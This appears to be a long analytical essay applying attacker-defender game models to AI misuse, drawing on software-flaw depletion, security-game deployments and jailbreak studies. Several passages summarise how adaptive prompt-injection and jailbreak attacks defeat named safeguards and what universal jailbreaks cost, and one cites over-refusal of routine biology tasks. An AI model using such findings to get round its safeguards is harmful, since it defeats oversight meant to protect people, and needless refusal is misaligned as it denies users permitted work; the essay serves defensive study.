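*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from practical experience. It argues that technical advances alone cannot guarantee safety, and recommends repeated rounds of red teaming and repair until a system withstands a wide range of attacks. The aim is to increase the resources an attack requires, which is also what matters in the deterrence models.

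### Whether software flaws run out

Software security has a much longer record of people finding and fixing flaws. Fixing a program's flaws should leave fewer for attackers to find if the number is limited, but it hardly affects what attackers can do if the supply is practically endless.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (a 2004 workshop paper, published as a journal article in 2005), Rescorla questioned whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. Rescorla tracked flaws reported in four operating systems, including 111 in Windows NT 4.0 and 106 in Solaris 2.5.1. If flaws were running out, reports should have become less frequent as each system aged. Rescorla found no clear downward trend in any of the four and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

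This matters because publishing a flaw, even with a patch, helps criminals attack users who have not installed the patch. Let *C*ₚᵤᵦ be the cost of attacks after publication and *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ the cost of attacks by criminals who find the flaw first and keep it secret. If *p* is the chance that criminals would eventually find an unpublished flaw, publishing reduces the expected cost only if:

*p* × (*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ

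For example, if secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, *p* must be above 80%. When the supply of flaws is practically endless, criminals are unlikely to find the same one, so *p* is far too low.

Rescorla's data were too noisy to settle the question. The fitted line for Solaris sloped downwards, but the slope was not statistically significant. Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there was none, especially when the records often omitted which versions of a program a flaw affected.

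Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, used better records. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each flaw through the source code to find when it was introduced. They counted 87 flaws that were reported over 7.5 years and had been in the code since the start of that period. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the original flaws by the end.

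This is good evidence of depletion, but the process was slow. Finding half of the 87 flaws took more than two and a half years. If the 67.6% estimate is right, there were about 129 flaws originally. If all were equally easy to find, each had about a 14% chance of discovery per year, and by the reasoning behind the coverage theorem, the developers would need 63 years to be 99% sure that none was left. The real figure would probably be higher, because the flaws that remain are probably harder to find than those already fixed. Equally findable flaws would produce an exponential decline in reports, and Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models did not fit their data.

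They also could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports would have fallen if researchers had lost interest in old code, even if many flaws remained. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020 and found that both OpenBSD and the Firefox browser had become more secure with age. But newer code was not necessarily safer than older code, so developers can introduce new flaws as they fix old ones.

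The search effort changed abruptly in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest that Anthropic described, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old, so it must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

Firefox is the clearest example of the change. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Anthropic model led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser, and that Mythos Preview then led to 271 in a version released in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in all of April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

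A better search method exposed many more flaws in Firefox after years of data had suggested that the browser was becoming safer. People had already found many of the flaws that were worth their time to look for. A falling rate of discovery is therefore evidence of depletion only for attackers who search in roughly the same way as the defenders.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is more optimistic. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he calls the defects "finite" and thinks that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. This is some evidence that AI is exhausting a known kind of flaw instead of revealing a new kind. But the newer OpenAI model in Riley's report later found 81 high-severity flaws in the same browser, so the April search had not found them all,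 unless most of those flaws were in new code.

A cleaner test would be to scan the same code several times with one model, fixing every flaw it finds and making no other changes. If each scan finds much less than the last, the flaws that model can find are running out. A scan with a stronger model would then show how much the first model had missed.

Even if software flaws run out, jailbreaks may not. A company can leave old code unchanged for years, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement may bring back old attacks or allow new ones.

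### What a defender gains by committing first

The order of moves raises a separate problem. Revealing a plan to an opponent, as the leader in a Stackelberg game does, sounds like a disadvantage, but it can change what the opponent wants to do. In the coin-toss example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
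|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader should play top, because it gives the leader 1 more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader openly commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing between top and bottom by a coin toss, left and right are equally good for the follower. If the follower then plays right, the leader is equally likely to get 3 or 2, an average of 2.5. In practice, the leader would commit to playing bottom slightly more than half the time, to give the follower a reason to choose right.

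All of this depends on the follower seeing the commitment. A follower who doesn't know about the coin toss will expect top and play left. The leader then gets 0.5 on average, half what it would have got without committing.

Korzhyk and colleagues found that the defender in a security game can usually use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching. They proved that if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. In their simulations, this was almost always true even when the condition did not hold.

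This reassurance applies only when the attacker strikes one target. When the attacker could strike several, the best commitment was not an equilibrium strategy in a relatively large number of games. Someone attacking a chatbot can try several domains in one day, and an automated attacker can try them all at once. An AI developer should therefore not assume that one plan is best against both observant and unobservant attackers.

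Deterrence depends even more on what the attacker knows. In the discovery race with *θ* = 4 and all the rates at 1, the attacker's best search effort is 1. If the defender raises the discovery rate to 4, searching is no longer profitable. But an attacker who has not noticed the change will keep searching as before and succeed 20% of the time. The attacker loses money on average, but the defender still suffers those breaches.

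A developer that wants to deter attacks therefore has a reason to advertise how strong its safeguards are. It may also have a reason to hide how they work, since an attacker can use the details to get around them. It can do both to some extent, for example by publishing how quickly it fixes jailbreaks and bans accounts without describing what its filters look for.

### Tests in which the attacker moves last

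Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets and always guards the first. The defender tests this plan on a record of past attacks, all on the first target, and every attack fails. Once real attackers see the plan, they strike the second target and succeed every time. The test was misleading because the attackers in the record had chosen their targets before the defender chose a plan.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that many evaluations of AI safeguards had the same weakness. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to prevent jailbreaks, and others to prevent prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in material that an AI system reads to make the system act against its user's wishes.

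The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets and no adjustment for the particular defence. Most reported success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, which study the defence in place and design the attack against it. The attackers were automated systems with large computing budgets, along with more than 500 people in an online competition. The automated attackers achieved these success rates:

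| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
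| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Known attacks had succeeded far less often in fixed tests, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of tasks, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time.

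Hiding MELON's design reduced the attack success rate from 95% to 76%, but most attacks still succeeded. An attacker who can send many messages and watch the results can adapt to a defence without seeing it.

In their 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests let them see a filter's confidence score, which a real chatbot might not reveal. They did not try to measure the resources the attacks required. The success rates therefore show that working attacks exist and that determined attackers can find them, but not how many real criminals would make the effort or what value of *θ* to use in a deterrence model. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

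Nasr and colleagues also studied each defence mainly on its own, while large developers combine several layers with account monitoring. Some of these systems now take more effort to jailbreak. But a developer cannot assume that combining layers will fix the problem, since the attacks also worked when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the defender's responses. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had responded in earlier ones, but the defender started each round with no memory. The share of contests in which the attacker succeeded was:

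| Defender | First round only | Up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the contests ended, so the rate after 15 rounds is not an upper limit. Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Repetition alone could explain part of this increase. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed about 14% of the time, which is not far below the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which only some attackers could see their earlier attempts. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none. In these scenarios, learning from the defender accounted for most of the increase.

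When successful attacks were replayed, they worked 67% of the time against the original defender but only 12% of the time against the other two models. This helps explain why fixed tests can be so reassuring. A developer that tests its model on attacks designed for another model will see most of them fail, and will learn little about attacks designed for its own.

Average success rates can also mislead because they assume an attacker who picks scenarios at random, while an attacker who plays a best response will choose the scenario where the model is weakest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average, but in a larger follow-up on a scenario that involved protecting a secret, it lost 30 of 60 contests, while GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini lost 3. In a scenario involving false claims of authority, Gemini lost 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 lost 1 and Opus lost none.

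The follow-ups focused on scenarios that had already shown large differences. All three models have since been overtaken by newer ones. The attackers were AI models that sometimes refuse to attack, so capable people might have done better.

Defenders can adapt too. In three of the scenarios, letting the defender remember earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. Attackers given instructions written for a defender with memory won only 15% of contests. Some simple repairs worked against one family of attacks but not another. Adding a paragraph that told the model to trust its original task over later additions cut successful attacks from 13 of 45 to none in the false-authority scenario, but left them at 18 of 45 in the secret-keeping scenario.

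Who moves last therefore depends partly on how a developer releases its model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for new attacks and patch the model for every user. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can keep an unpatched copy and attack it for as long as they like.

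## How game models have done in airports, transit, wildlife protection and forecasting

Security agencies have planned patrols with attacker-defender games since 2007, so the models have a much longer practical record outside AI than within it. There is good evidence that they made patrols harder to predict, but almost none on whether they reduced attacks.

### Airports, flights and a harbour

Los Angeles airport police began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and a few months later to assign dog teams to its eight terminals. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the model as a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker, each of which picks a road or terminal or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on the chance of catching the attacker, the damage an attack would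 do and the attacker's abilities. ARMOR calculates the best probabilities for the police's possible placements and draws each day's schedule from them.

Three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored higher in the game model than six placed uniformly at random. With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR was certain to score higher, because it picks the schedule that scores best against the attackers in the model. The finding that three teams can outscore six is more informative, but it depends on payoffs that the researchers got by interviewing airport security experts.

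It is easier to show that ARMOR made the checkpoints less predictable. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes the old routine, in which a single checkpoint stayed in place all day and its location followed a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who recorded the sequence could predict where the checkpoint would be on a future day. Under ARMOR the checkpoints moved during the day, and one of them was used during the same shift 5% of the time in one week and 24% in the next. The police could have got much of this benefit by drawing lots, but that would not have favoured the more important targets.

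There is much less evidence about attacks. Seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints in January 2009 turned up firearms, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), an overview by researchers who helped build these systems, reports that police seized more guns and drugs after ARMOR arrived. But the airport's security budget rose at about the same time, which let the police run several checkpoints a day instead of one, and more checkpoints would have found more guns under any schedule.

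Attack counts would not have settled whether ARMOR worked either, because serious attacks are rare. Suppose an airport expects one per decade and a new schedule halves that rate. The chance of a decade without an attack rises only from 37% to 61%, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence that the schedule had worked. A gunman killed a security officer at the Los Angeles airport in November 2013, but that is equally weak evidence against ARMOR. Taylor and colleagues considered switching such a system on and off on different days and comparing the results, but thought this impractical at best and possibly unethical.

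Tsai, Rathi and colleagues (2009) introduced a second program, IRIS, for the US Federal Air Marshals Service, which had a harder scheduling problem. A dog team can go to any terminal, but a marshal has to fly a tour that ends where it began. Korzhyk and colleagues treat the flights as targets and the possible tours as the defender's options, so covering one flight usually means covering a return flight too. According to Perrault and colleagues, the Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS and found it useful, and the marshals were still using it in 2020. That agency runs the air marshal service, so its evaluation was not independent.

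The US Coast Guard has used PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. The program chooses when each patrol starts, which areas it visits and how thoroughly it inspects each one (An, Shieh and colleagues, *PROTECT*, 2012). Risk analysts supplied the payoffs by estimating the economic damage and loss of life from an attack on each target. PROTECT was the first deployed system to model attackers using quantal response instead of assuming they are perfectly rational.

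Before PROTECT, Coast Guard patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped sharply on another, and on certain days some valuable targets got fewer visits than lesser ones. Afterwards the weekly drop disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. If 60 patrols start at random among 24 hours, chance will leave about two of those hours empty, but one Coast Guard user suspected a fault when no patrol in a 60-day test started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. People tend to expect randomness to look more even than it is, as the tennis players did when they switched serve direction too often, which is a good reason to let software draw the schedule.

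An and colleagues also report that a team of mock attackers judged deterrence to be stronger after PROTECT, though the team could only guess what a real attacker would have noticed. Local businesses remarked that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time", although the number of boats had not increased. Crews had documented no illicit activity before the change and some after it, but they had also received better guidance on how to patrol. The rise in reports suggests that crews were noticing more illicit activity, but it can't show that terrorist planning had declined.

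### Fare checks in Los Angeles

Fare evasion does far less harm than terrorism, but it happens often enough to allow a controlled comparison. The Los Angeles Metro system in the study had no ticket barriers, so officers checked passengers on trains and in stations. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) tested two ways of scheduling those checks over 21 weekdays in summer 2013.

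The researchers' first attempt had failed. In four of five early trials, officers missed their train because of an interruption, such as writing a citation or making an arrest, and the rest of their schedule became useless. The researchers rebuilt the model so that a phone could give officers a new plan from wherever they were. In the main test, delays forced 18 of these updates during the 11 days of game-theoretic patrols.

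On those 11 days a pair of officers followed schedules from the game. On the other 10 days a pair followed schedules that chose each move uniformly at random. The officers didn't know which kind they had. They could also abandon an unpromising location for one they thought better, and they did so on 8 of the 10 random days but never on a game-theoretic day. The random schedules therefore had some help from the officers' own judgement. The averages for each 30 minutes of patrol were:

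| | Game-theoretic schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Violations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| All captures | 15.52 | 9.55 |

The game-theoretic schedule produced 63% more captures than the random one, a statistically significant difference, but officers also checked 59% more passengers. They caught 16.0% of the passengers they checked under the game-theoretic schedule and 15.7% under the random one, so nearly all of the gain came from sending officers to busier trains and stations rather than to places where a larger share of passengers had not paid.

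A much simpler plan, a fixed deployment at the most crowded stations, might have done as well, but Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test it. They expect passengers would eventually learn to avoid such a deployment, which is the usual argument for randomising. The experiment could not test that argument because 21 days was too short for passengers to learn either schedule. It does show that a game model can direct a patrol efficiently before anyone has started reacting to it.

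The model's predictions about deterrence also seem too sensitive to small changes. In the simulations, riders evade the fare whenever the expected fine is less than the $1.50 ticket. When simulated officers abandoned their schedule after any delay, raising the chance of a delay from zero to 5% increased predicted evasion on one line from 11% to 74%. Real commuters would probably not respond so sharply, because few of them know the expected fine to the cent.

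A longer experiment would need a better measure of success than captures. If riders started paying because they feared the patrols, captures would fall, and a successful schedule could look like a failing one. An AI company that measures success by the number of accounts it bans for misuse has the same problem.

### Predicting where poachers set snares

Wildlife parks offer a better test of whether the models can predict attackers. De Nittis and Trovò point out that poachers strike often and leave a lot of data. Poachers also tend to do little surveillance before each attack, so the usual assumption that the attacker has studied the defender's strategy fits them less well. In Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park, rangers remove more than a thousand snares a year, although at one point only 60 rangers patrolled nearly 4,000 square kilometres.

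Perrault and colleagues based their early models of poachers directly on the behavioural research on security games. They divided a park into one-kilometre squares and scored each with the same kind of weighted sum, here of features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. They say this approach was "only partially successful" on data from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park.

Two problems were that rangers had found snares in very few squares and that they sometimes missed snares they walked past. If rangers notice 40% of the snares they pass, a model fitted as if their records were complete will label most squares with snares as safe, and it will rate the squares they search least as the safest.

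In 2017 Debarun Kar and colleagues compared 41 models on records from the same park. A group of decision trees predicted poaching better than the models derived from quantal response. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a square has many animals and then whether it lies near a road. It can learn that roads matter only where animals are plentiful, whereas a plain weighted sum gives a road the same effect on the score everywhere. The trees also required no assumption about what poachers were trying to maximise.

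Kar's group then asked rangers to search two areas that the decision trees had marked as likely hotspots but that few patrols had visited. In one month the rangers found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months. That was promising, but one month in two chosen areas could have been luck. In a later eight-month test, rangers searched 27 areas, some with high predicted risk and some with low. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas. Because the predictions were made before the searches and the low-risk areas served as a comparison, this is some of the best evidence of predictive validity in the field.

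However, the evidence supports the statistical predictor, not the theory that poachers weigh up payoffs. Perrault and colleagues still used a game to plan patrols, but they predicted poachers' choices from data. Their planner uses the predictor's estimates to look for patrol routes that should uncover the most snares, subject to limits on distance and the need to return to base. An AI developer with thousands of recorded misuse attempts could do the same, though this would help little against a kind of attack that nobody has tried yet.

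The field tests also don't show how poachers respond when patrols change. Finding more snares removes an immediate danger to animals, but poachers may replace the snares or move to another part of the park.

### Whether attackers move elsewhere

Game models predict that protecting one target will make others more attractive, and economists have tested this prediction on terrorism. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in early 1973. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, using a statistical model that allowed each type of attack to depend on earlier levels of the others. After screening began, hijackings fell, while kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced hostage-takings in which groups seized a building, but increased assassinations.

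This is a success for the idea that attackers compare their options. An analyst who looked only at hijackings would have overestimated the benefit of the detectors. But the theory predicted only the direction of the change, and Enders and Sandler had to estimate its size from the data. They also tested the theory on past events. The detectors may not have caused all of the fall in hijackings, because Cuba had been a favourite destination for hijackers, and in February 1973 it and the United States agreed to prosecute or return them.

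Ordinary crime shifts less than the simplest models suggest. René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies in 1994 and found that 33 reported some displacement and 22 reported none. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of 574 comparisons, and in 27% they found that crime also fell at places or times the measure did not cover. Where they could compare sizes, the displaced crime was usually smaller than the original reduction.

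Partial displacement can happen even when every offender is rational. Suppose 100 people could each gain 10 from robbing one target or 6 from robbing the next best, and the minimum gain each would need to commit a robbery is spread evenly between 0 and 10. At first, all of them rob the better target. If the police then protect it completely, the 60 people who need less than 6 move to the other target and the remaining 40 give up. A model that doesn't let offenders give up would predict that all 100 move. ARMOR did let attackers stay away, but the modeller still had to guess how attractive that option was.

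Evaluators mostly look for displacement in neighbouring streets, so they may miss offenders who travel further or switch to a different crime. Most burglars are also less determined than a terrorist group that has already decided to attack someone. The criminology reviews are therefore a better guide to opportunists, while Enders and Sandler's results are a better guide to committed attackers.

### Game theorists against role-players

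A game theorist can also make forecasts without a formal model, by thinking through what each side wants. Kesten Green tested this in a 2002 study. He wrote disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a sit-in by artists, and asked people to choose the outcome from a short list. Some of the forecasters were game theorists. Others, mostly students, used their unaided judgement. A third group acted out the conflict in the roles of the parties, and Green counted the decision they reached as a forecast.

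| Method | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 158 | 64% |

Random guessing would have been right a little over a quarter of the time. In 2005 Green added two more conflicts, and the game theorists' advantage over unaided judges nearly disappeared. Both groups were right about 30% of the time, while the role-players were right 62% of the time.

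Critics replied that this tested game theorists rather than game theory. Green's descriptions contained no payoffs, and the experts did not have to build a model before they answered. The experts also differed from the students in age and experience, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their training. Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues proposed judging models of games with known payoffs by how many observations of real play a forecaster would need before the average of those observations predicted as well as the model.

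These are fair objections to the claim that game theory has no predictive value. They are a weaker defense of asking a strategy expert what an adversary will do, since such experts usually have no agreed payoffs either. The small number of conflicts is a more serious weakness. The hundreds of forecasts covered only eight disputes, and a different selection might have narrowed the gap.

Role-playing also needed many people. The first study used 933 participants to produce 158 role-play forecasts, or about six per forecast. Role-playing probably did better partly because people could respond to each other's moves, which is hard to imagine from a written description. A red team gives an AI developer something similar, because its members react to the actual safeguards. But Green's participants were settling disputes between known parties, and a group that negotiates realistically may not be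 good at finding a jailbreak.

### Bioterrorism and fixed probabilities

The US Department of Homeland Security left the attacker's reasoning almost entirely out of its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by the harm they might cause. The assessment divided an attack into a long chain of steps, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it and releasing it. Experts estimated probabilities for the steps, and a computer combined these with casualty estimates.

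This method works well for a nuclear power station, where valves fail by chance. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council objected that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions the same way, as random events with fixed probabilities. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other faults. Taylor and colleagues cite similar criticism from Vicki Bier and colleagues, who warn that a static model can exaggerate the value of a defence by ignoring how attackers could get around it.

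Ignoring attackers' ability to switch pathogens can double a vaccine's estimated benefit. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of involving a pathogen that would kill 1,000 people and a 40% chance of involving one that would kill 500, for an expected toll of 800. A perfect vaccine against the first pathogen appears to save 600 lives, leaving an expected toll of 200. But if everyone who would have used the first pathogen switches to the second, the toll is 500 and the vaccine saves only 300 lives. If a share *s* of them switch and the rest give up, the expected toll is 200 + 300*s*.

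In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues argued that probability trees remain useful and that their probabilities can depend on the defences in place. This answers part of the objection, because if experts revised their estimates for every proposed vaccine, the calculation would include the attacker's switch to another pathogen. But the experts would then be working out the attacker's reaction themselves, without writing down their reasoning.

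In 2011 Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox pointed out that attackers can do research before they act, so they may know things about their own options that the defender doesn't. Better-calibrated experts would not solve this problem. Suppose there are ten possible attacks, and the defender correctly believes that each has an independent 10% chance of working. An attacker who picks one blindly has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who can test all ten first has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work well across a range of attackers' beliefs, instead of relying on the defender's single best estimate.

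The critics made the stronger case, and it supports the claim that modelling an attacker's reaction can work better than ignoring it. It doesn't support any particular model of that reaction, because bioterrorist attacks have been too rare for anyone to test the two methods against real outcomes. In the vaccine example, an analyst who cannot estimate *s* can still report that the vaccine would save between 300 and 600 lives, and check whether it would be worth buying if it saved only 300.

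## What the models predict about jailbreaks and what has been observed

Bioterrorist attacks have been too rare to test a model against, but people try to jailbreak chatbots every day. Their attempts allow a check on five predictions that follow from the models of AI misuse described earlier:

1. More defensive effort raises the attacker's cost.
2. Attackers move to the weakest provider or domain.
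3. The contest settles into a steady state.
4. Enough defence deters attackers altogether.
5. Repeated repair closes a finite set of holes.

The evidence for the first prediction is good. Fixes work against known attacks but often do not last. The other three predictions are harder to judge, because most of the data come from red teams, which keep attacking whether or not a criminal would.

### Whether effort makes jailbreaks harder

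The best-known evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later system. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The comparison covers only two systems, though, and the experts broke the earlier one with an attack that someone else had already published. A criminal could have used that attack too, so the 40-fold increase is a fair measure of how much harder an attacker's job became. But blocking that one attack alone might have produced much of the increase.

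Differences within a single system are better evidence, because the developer and the system's abilities stay the same. The model that took hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took only minutes for other harmful requests, and Davies attributes the gap to the company's dedicated work on biology. Davies also found that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and about 5 hours for another's.

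The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse with few legitimate counterparts is easier to block without hindering ordinary users, which may also explain part of the gap between domains. It also found that safeguard coverage was uneven within domains, with some systems answering certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

The cleanest test of a safeguard is to add it to one model and change nothing else. Anthropic did this in early 2025 with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also made the model about 24% more expensive to run and increased refusals of harmless requests by about 0.4 percentage points.

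Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report weaknesses in the filters. In it, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public challenge, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking an improved version. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 3,700 hours include time spent by novices and by people who repeated each other's work, so the person who found the universal jailbreak probably spent far less time.

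FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, similarly reports in its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5's safeguards against weapons misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

A developer can also put effort into refusing more requests of every kind, which hinders honest users as well as attackers. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test of 16 AI configurations on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many configurations refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. This would not count as a problem in a game like Han and Zhu's, where the defender loses nothing by turning away honest users.

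### The price of a universal jailbreak

The deterrence models require the attacker's cost and gain to be in the same units, but hours of expert time are hard to convert into money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI estimated the attacker's cost in dollars for four companies' flagship models in July 2026.

The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed that test too, they tried it on all 72. A jailbreak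 counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

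The $58 is the total cost of the random search divided by the 63 finds. An attacker who wants just one jailbreak has to find it and then confirm that it is reliable, which costs more. Timm and colleagues put this cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain, with biology excluded. An attacker who skipped the cheap first screen would pay about 5 to 11 times as much. These prices cover only the charges for using the models, not wages, the cost of building the tools or the risk of losing an account.

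A real criminal could therefore need much more effort than a red team, or almost none if someone else has already published a jailbreak that works.

The search found no working jailbreaks against the two strongest models, so FAR.AI gives a minimum price for them instead. A search that finds three working jailbreaks on average will find none only about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues therefore treat three as the most their search could have been expected to find, and calculate that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. This minimum depends on the size of the search as well as the strength of the safeguards. If the team had tried ten times as many combinations without success, the minimum would have been about ten times higher. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same minimum in biology, where the search also found nothing against them.

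FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that prices differ more than a hundredfold, but it compares an average price per jailbreak found with a minimum price for finding the first one. If both prices are for a first jailbreak, the minimum for the strongest models is 69 to 139 times the estimate for Grok 4.5, so the reported spread is roughly right outside biology. The announcement also claims that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, which conflicts with the finding that the model had no universal jailbreak in biology.

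Even that finding is uncertain. FAR.AI used an AI model to judge the answers, and it missed a third of the successes in biology that human judges found. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would have scored about 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses were probably uneven, since the same method found ten biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The zeros for the strongest models look more reliable. When people checked 200 randomly chosen responses from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks.

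FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, the kind that broke nearly every defence Nasr and colleagues examined. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. The two results are compatible, because an attack can extract some dangerous information without working on three quarters of a long list of requests. But $14,200 is a minimum for only one method of searching, and a cleverer attacker might pay less.

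Newer models still differ in how often jailbreaks succeed, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Single jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries against Astra, or about 12 against Neon, for an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons. Succeeding on one request is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's prices.

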